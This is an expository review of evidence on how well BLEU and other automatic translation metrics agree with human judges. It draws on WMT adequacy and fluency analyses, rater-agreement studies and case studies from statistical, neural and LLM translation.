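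WMT's main results compare metrics with overall ratings that reflect both adequacy and fluency. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used expert MQM annotations from 2023 and 2024 to give each system separate adequacy and fluency scores.

Ranking the systems by adequacy alone matched the overall human ranking for 96% of pairs, while ranking them by fluency matched it for 76%. This is mainly because the systems' average scores varied more in adequacy (variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12). In those years, a metric that agreed with the overall ratings therefore mostly reflected differences in adequacy.

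In about 28% of the pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. The next table shows how often each metric preferred the more adequate system, both when that system was also more fluent and when it wasn't. The last column combines the two figures into an approximate share for all pairs.

| Metric | Correct when both favor one system | Prefers the more adequate system when they conflict | Prefers the more adequate system, all pairs |
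|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74% | 71% | about 73% |
| chrF | 76% | 71% | about 75% |
| COMET-22 | 90% | 67% | about 83% |
| MetricX-24 | 94% | 64% | about 85% |
| AdequacyX | 93% | 65% | about 85% |
| FluencyX | 84% | 22% | about 66% |

BLEU's higher figure than COMET-22 in the middle column doesn't show that it is a better guide to adequacy. AdequacyX, which Shayegh and colleagues trained only on errors of meaning, has a lower figure there than BLEU, so the column can't be a measure of how well a metric detects such errors. BLEU preferred the more adequate system in 71% of pairs when the other system was more fluent, and in 74% when the more adequate system was also more fluent. Fluency therefore had little influence on its ranking, while most of the trained metrics in the table lost far more accuracy when adequacy and fluency conflicted. Over all pairs, BLEU chose the less adequate system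 in about 27% of cases, compared with 17% for COMET-22.

Another analysis by Shayegh and colleagues bears more directly on harmful substitutions. They took pairs of translations of the same segment that had equal fluency scores but different adequacy scores, and measured how much each metric's score changed. On average, BLEU fell by 1.2 points for each MQM point of lost adequacy, or about 6 points for a major error. A single harmless synonym can lower BLEU by more than that. In the middle of a 25-word sentence that otherwise matches its reference completely, it lowers the score by about 11 points. The drop is usually smaller, because real output rarely matches its reference that closely.

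To compare metrics with different scales, the team adjusted these changes for how much each metric's scores vary between translations of the same segment. A metric that depended only on adequacy would get 1. COMET-22 got 0.593, BLEU 0.383 and chrF 0.149, so a large part of the variation in BLEU scores is mostly unrelated to adequacy.

These figures don't separate wrong words from other errors of meaning, such as omissions, additions and misread clauses. Nobody can repeat the analysis on most of the 2025 data, because 14 of that year's 16 language pairs used Error Span Annotation, which doesn't record error types.

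The results also depend on which systems are compared. Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems by sorting the real translations of each segment from most to least adequate, so that one system always had the most adequate translation, another the next, and so on. They built a second set by sorting for fluency. With this more balanced set of systems, BLEU preferred the more adequate system in only 59% of conflicting pairs, down from 71%, while the figure for COMET-22 rose from 67% to 73%.

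Shayegh and Kazemi later objected that such artificial systems behave unlike real ones. They instead weight the real systems unequally to give adequacy and fluency the desired influence. Changing the weights reordered several versions of MetricX and xCOMET on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but hardly changed their order on the 2024 English-to-German data. They also found that randomly removing a few systems can change the ranking of metrics, even if the balance between adequacy and fluency stays the same. Small differences between metrics in a single year's table are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

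### How far raters agree with each other

Human ratings also contain errors, which limit the agreement any metric can reach. In Tencent's test for *Hy-MT3*, the ten annotators' scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100.

If such deviations are independent and one translation is truly 5 points better than another, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 22 points, and a single rater scores the better translation higher only about 59% of the time. When scores are averaged over 300 segments, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the better system almost always scores higher. (The calculation slightly overstates the noise, because a strict rater is usually strict with both translations.) This averaging is probably the main reason every metric agrees with people better on systems than on segments.

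When a metric and a rater score a single segment differently, the rater may therefore be the one who is wrong. Kanojia and colleagues found that three reference-free metrics, MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET, agreed with WMT's 2025 raters on which translation was better in only 56% to 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But Tencent's own annotators averaged just 54.7% against the corrected expert scores.

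Raters don't reliably agree even on the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues took every translation that one rater had scored below 10 out of 100 and tested whether low scores from a second rater or a metric identified the same ones. They report F1, which is high only if the low scores identify most of the bad translations and few others.

| Translation from English into | Second rater | Claude 4 | COMET-22 | BLEU | Sentinel, source only |
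|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 42% | 18% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 30% | 39% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 44% | 35% | 26% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

The second rater did well in Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many of the worst translations were in the wrong script or a mixture of languages. In Russian, the second rater did no better than the sentinel that receives only the source. Presumably, when one person scored a translation into Russian below 10, the other usually thought its fault less serious or didn't notice it.

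In Serbian, where the raters did agree, BLEU was far less reliable than Claude 4 or COMET-22 at identifying the bad translations. A very low BLEU score is a poor sign of a bad translation if acceptable translations with unexpected wording also score very low.

### Why a high correlation doesn't settle how substitutions score

A metric can agree well with human raters without being able to detect a wrong word. FluencyX receives only the translation, so it cannot detect that "Norway" should be "Tunisia". In the 2023 and 2024 data, it still ranked the same system higher as human raters did in 69.7% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for BLEU. When the more fluent system was also the more adequate one, FluencyX was correct in 84% of pairs and BLEU in 74%. Good systems tend to be good in several ways, so a metric can often identify the better one by measuring a quality that correlates with adequacy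 instead of adequacy itself.

An invented example shows the same thing for overlap. Each of these five systems makes some harmful and some harmless substitutions per 100 words, and a simple metric deducts one point for each one, harmful or not.

| System | Harmful | Harmless | Points deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| E | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| F | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| G | 20 | 11 | 31 |

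The correlation between harmful substitutions and points deducted is 0.98, and all ten pairs are in the right order. Yet the metric treats "doctor" and "lawyer" alike. It does well because the systems differ greatly in how many errors they make and only slightly in how many synonyms they use. For system C, five of every six points deducted are for correct words.

Now suppose a developer replaces C with a new version that makes 1 harmful substitution and 13 harmless ones. The new version loses 14 points and falls behind D, although it makes a fifth as many errors. The correlation over the five systems is still about 0.96, so a table of correlations would not show that the metric had ranked the best system second.

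Rare errors have even less effect on the results of these campaigns. Suppose a system gets one name wrong in every 50 segments, and each error lowers its score by 5 MQM points. Its average score per segment then falls by 0.1 points. In the 2023 and 2024 data, the standard deviation of the systems' average adequacy penalties was about 0.6 points, six times that drop. A metric could therefore miss all of these errors and still rank nearly all the systems correctly.

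## Individual comparisons of BLEU with human judges

WMT's evaluations average over so many systems and languages that they rarely show why BLEU and people disagreed in a particular case. Smaller studies sometimes do, because a reader can examine the individual texts, reference and systems. These studies can show that BLEU makes large errors and under what conditions, but not how common those errors are. Researchers often pick material on which they expect BLEU to fail, print the most striking sentences, and rarely write a paper just to report that BLEU and the judges agreed.

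### Systems that learned their wording from different places

In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain that English speakers produced this entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were statistical systems trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to BLEU. BLEU explained 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among those six, but 14% when the edited entry was included.

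For one sentence, the reference says an Iranian minister "would boycott the conference". The edited entry says he "will not attend the conference", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. A statistical system left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, yet it matched 27 single words in the four references, while the edited entry matched only 24. Callison-Burch and colleagues also mention "interfering" for "meddling" as a synonym that BLEU would miss, but the statistical system used "interfering" too, so that word can't explain the difference between the two.

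In their second case, they used French sentences from the European Parliament to compare Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems trained on the Parliament's own translations. They gave one of the statistical systems so little training data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested. Presumably the statistical systems had learned the Parliament translators' stock phrases, which are also common in the references, and Systran had not. The test doesn't separate the effect of word choice on the BLEU scores from the effect of word order.

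The same problem came up when neural systems began to replace statistical ones. In 2017, Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues trained a neural and a statistical system on identical legal, medical and technical texts for each of five language pairs (*Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production*). They limited the neural training to four days. For each target language, three translation students who were native speakers compared the two systems' translations of 200 English segments.

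| English into | BLEU, statistical | BLEU, neural | Judges preferred statistical | Judges preferred neural | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19% | 56% | 24% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% | 10% |

In all five languages, BLEU ranked the statistical system higher, but the judges preferred the neural one. The gap in Japanese was 23 points, far more than the 3 points that usually indicate a real difference in quality among recent WMT systems.

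Shterionov and colleagues then looked at the segments on which all three judges agreed. The translation the judges preferred had the lower BLEU score in 48% of cases when it was neural, averaged over the five languages, but in only 6% when it was statistical. BLEU was therefore little better than chance at recognising a better neural translation. The paper's text describes the 48% the other way round, as the share of low-scoring neural translations that the judges preferred, but its calculation gives the figure as stated here.

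Shterionov and colleagues give the example of a German sentence about dossiers that a ministry must analyse. The statistical translation has a BLEU score of 58 and the neural one 0, although they consider the neural one better. The statistical system reproduced ten consecutive words of the reference. One of them is *Dienststellen* ("departments"), which corresponds to nothing in the English source, so the system had probably seen the whole phrase in its training data. The neural system wrote *Ministerium*, which matches "ministry" in the source, where the reference has *Minister*. It also wrote *Volkswirtschaft* for *Wirtschaft*, both of which can mean "economy".

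Word choice explains only part of this gap. If the neural sentence had used the reference's words for "economy and scientific policy", its BLEU score would have been about 18, still 40 points behind. Much of the rest comes from sentence structure. The neural sentence puts the ministry's responsibilities before the noun, as formal German often does, which breaks up the runs of words that BLEU counts.

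The German averages support the same conclusion. Shterionov and colleagues also report an F-measure, a score normally based on single matching words, and the neural system scored marginally higher on it, 62.5 to 62.0. It shared about as many words with the references as the statistical system did, so its lower BLEU score must come mainly from how those words were arranged. In the other four languages, the neural system's F-measure was lower as well, by 2 to 11 points, so differences in vocabulary may explain more of its lower BLEU scores in those languages.

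### Why another study found BLEU reliable on neural output

Chinea-Rios, Peris and Casacuberta (2018), in *Are Automatic Metrics Robust and Reliable in Specific Machine Translation Tasks?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They deliberately chose English-to-Spanish translations on which automatic metrics disagreed. Sixteen native Spanish speakers, none professional translators, rated 320 translations for how well each conveyed the meaning of the reference. The texts came from three fields the systems had not been built for. One of the neural systems had extra training on machine-made translations of similar texts.

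The table gives the correlation between metric scores and human ratings for single sentences.

| Text | Metric | Statistical | Neural | Neural, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | BLEU | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| | METEOR | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Printer manuals | BLEU | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | METEOR | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Online shops | BLEU | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
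| | METEOR | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Chinea-Rios and colleagues conclude that metrics are most reliable on neural output. This holds for METEOR in all three fields, but not for BLEU on the shop texts. The correlations are also imprecise, because each is based on only 24 to 48 sentences. With 24 sentences, a measured correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.80.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict Shterionov's result. A correlation within one system's output measures how well BLEU separates that system's good sentences from its bad ones. If BLEU took 10 points off every neural translation because of its unfamiliar wording, the correlation within the neural output would stay the same, but the neural system could still score below a worse statistical one.

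The averages for whole systems show that BLEU can err in either direction.

| Text | System | BLEU | Human rating, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Statistical | 33.2 | 58.4 |
| | Neural | 34.1 | 64.7 |
| | Neural, with extra training | 32.2 | 66.3 |
| Online shops | Statistical | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| | Neural | 25.5 | 40.7 |
| | Neural, with extra training | 30.3 | 43.3 |

On the technology texts, the system with the highest human rating had the lowest BLEU score. On the shop texts, the neural system with extra training scored 4 BLEU points higher than the statistical one, but human raters scored it 16 points lower. The extra training may have taught it the vocabulary of online shops without making it much more accurate. The raters saw only a small random sample from each system, so the human averages are rough, but a 16-point gap is hard to explain by sampling alone. These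 results suggest that BLEU underrates whichever system's wording is further from the reference than its quality warrants, which in 2017 was often, but not always, the neural one.

### Changes to a single system

Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, whose wording habits should stay much the same. Two later studies found BLEU misleading even for this purpose.

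The first comparison comes from the travel site Booking.com. In *Toward a full-scale neural machine translation in production*, Levin, Dhanuka and colleagues (2017) trained English-to-German systems of the same kind on different amounts of data, from 1 million to 10 million sentences. Professional translators scored 200 sentences for adequacy and fluency, two translators per sentence. They rated the system with the most training data clearly highest, but BLEU ranked a system with less data above it, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have decided that the extra data had stopped helping.

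Levin and colleagues don't analyse which words differed, so this result isn't evidence about synonyms in particular. They do describe one harmful substitution, in which an early version of their system turned a 55-minute car ride into a 5-minute one, and they note that BLEU doesn't adequately reflect such errors. They fixed it by replacing distances with placeholders before translation and putting the numbers back afterwards. For other costly mistakes, such as promising free parking where the English only mentions parking, they built a separate check. One program classifies the English sentence, another classifies the German, and the check flags any pair whose classifications differ.

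In the second study, *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) changed only the instructions to a language model. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second added background on the article, the third told the model to act as an expert news translator, and the fourth combined both with a description of the readers and the purpose. Each prompt was written in three languages, which gave 48 translations. Two professionals compared each translation with the Spanish and agreed on a single list of its errors.

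| Prompt | BLEU | Human score, out of 10 | Style errors | Mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 48.8 | 7.84 | 76 | 0 |
| With background | 48.4 | 8.30 | 63 | 3 |
| Expert role | 48.3 | 8.35 | 69 | 3 |
| Full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 59 | 3 |

BLEU's order is exactly the reverse of the human order. Lai and Li think this is probably because there was only one reference, and a model told to write for a particular audience moves away from that reference's wording. This is plausible, but they had no second reference to test it. The largest BLEU gap, 2.2 points, is also below the 3 points at which human ratings usually confirm a difference, although the order was the same for all four articles.

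This reversal may have little to do with BLEU wrongly penalising synonyms. BERTScore, which gives credit for related words, ranked the prompts in the same wrong order as BLEU, and 77% of the errors concerned style, such as awkward phrasing. If the annotators had counted only mistranslations, the plain prompt would have come first, as it did with BLEU. But there were only nine mistranslations, spread evenly over three prompts and apparently over the three prompt languages, so they could all be the same mistake repeated. The study is good evidence that BLEU can miss an improvement in style, but very weak evidence about how well it judges meaning.

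### Single sentences in Esperanto

In a comparison on Esperanto, a constructed language with regular grammar, BLEU did well at ranking systems but badly at ranking translations of individual sentences. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) used three neural systems to translate 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. For each direction, one of the researchers picked the best and worst of the three versions without using a reference translation. The table shows how often each metric ranked the better of two translations higher.

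| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ (chrF with some word matching) | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

With about 300 comparisons, 52.2% is indistinguishable from guessing. Yet over the full test set of 1,012 sentences, NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model, had the highest BLEU score in both translation directions, and the annotators also clearly preferred it.

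It's unclear why BLEU did so much worse into Esperanto. One possible reason is that Esperanto builds words freely from roots and affixes, which may give a translator several correct words where Spanish has one. But every metric did worse in that direction, and the annotator's preference for NLLB was weaker, so the translations were probably harder to tell apart. Each direction also had a different annotator, so personal taste could account for some of the gap. The references are also flawed, because translators made both the Spanish and the Esperanto texts from English. Neither is a translation of the other, so a system can lose points for following its actual source.

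The annotators' comments include several relevant substitutions. NLLB translated the Esperanto for "snowboard" piece by piece as *tabla de nieve* ("board of snow"), which is understandable but isn't what Spanish speakers normally say. A version of Meta's Llama model changed red beet juice to *jugo de betún* ("shoe polish juice"). Another system changed variations in temperature to *temperaturkatastrofoj* ("temperature catastrophes").

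### What a wrong drug name costs

The clearest recent case is *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated twenty passages of Galen's Greek, ten from a philosophical work on the body and ten from a book of drug recipes. At least two specialists marked the errors in every translation without knowing which model had written it, then agreed on a final list. They started from a score of 100 and deducted 1 point for each minor error per 100 words, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one.

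| Passage from the drug book | Model | Expert score | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | GPT-5 | 95.7 | 9.1 | 75.7 |
| 6 | Gemini | 95.8 | 21.4 | 78.7 |
| 8 | Gemini | 65.8 | 18.0 | 74.7 |
| 8 | Claude | 21.8 | 19.4 | 74.0 |
| 8 | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 73.3 |

An excellent translation of passage 6 has less than half the BLEU score of Claude's very bad translation of passage 8, so a BLEU score can't be read as a measure of adequacy. But the two passages have different references, so comparing them isn't a fair test of whether BLEU can rank translations. The two translations of passage 6 are a better test because they have the same source and reference. Their expert scores are practically the same, yet one has more than twice the BLEU score of the other.

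BLEU gave its lowest score to the translation that the experts rated 0.0. COMET gave that translation 73.3, slightly more than the 72.9 it gave to a version of another passage that the experts rated 88.3.

The study lists scores for all 60 translations, so one can count how often BLEU ranked two versions of the same passage correctly. For the drug book, BLEU was right in 15 of 30 pairs, the same as guessing would give, and COMET was right in 16. For the philosophical work, BLEU was right in 18 of 29 pairs. Many of these pairs differ by less than a point in expert score, so any ranking of them is doubtful. But BLEU was right in only 13 of the 22 pairs that differ by more than 5 points.

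BLEU's correlation with the expert scores on the drug book was nevertheless 0.42, probably mostly because of two passages full of rare drug terms, which all three models translated badly. Those two passages had an average BLEU score of 13.7, against 18.0 for the other eight. On the philosophical work, where nearly all the translations were good, the correlation was −0.08.

The references account for another large effect, the gap between BLEU's average of 33.3 on the philosophical work and 17.1 on the drug book. Without the three hardest passages from the drug book, the expert scores for the two books are within about 2 points of each other, but the BLEU gap hardly changes. The philosophical work had two references, both published English translations, while the drug book had only one, written for the study. The models may also have seen the published translations in training and picked up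 some of their phrases.

Some of the missing matches must be harmless substitutions. The specialists note that Galen's *pepsis* can be translated as "concoction" or "digestion", and *energeia* as "activity" or "function". But the study doesn't compare the translation that scored 9.1 with its reference word by word, so it's unclear how much of the low score comes from synonyms and how much from differences in sentence structure.

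The harmful substitutions are easier to trace. Of the 57 critical errors in the drug book, 20 involved minerals, 15 plants and 7 the properties of drugs. Many of the terms have clear English equivalents that a specialist would know. Claude's version of passage 8 has nine critical errors in roughly 300 words of English, which took about 75 points off its expert score. If each error is a single wrong word and the errors are randomly placed, the earlier approximation for scattered substitutions implies that they lowered its BLEU score by only about 1.5 points. The two versions of passage 6 differ by 12.3 BLEU points, although the experts found them equally good.
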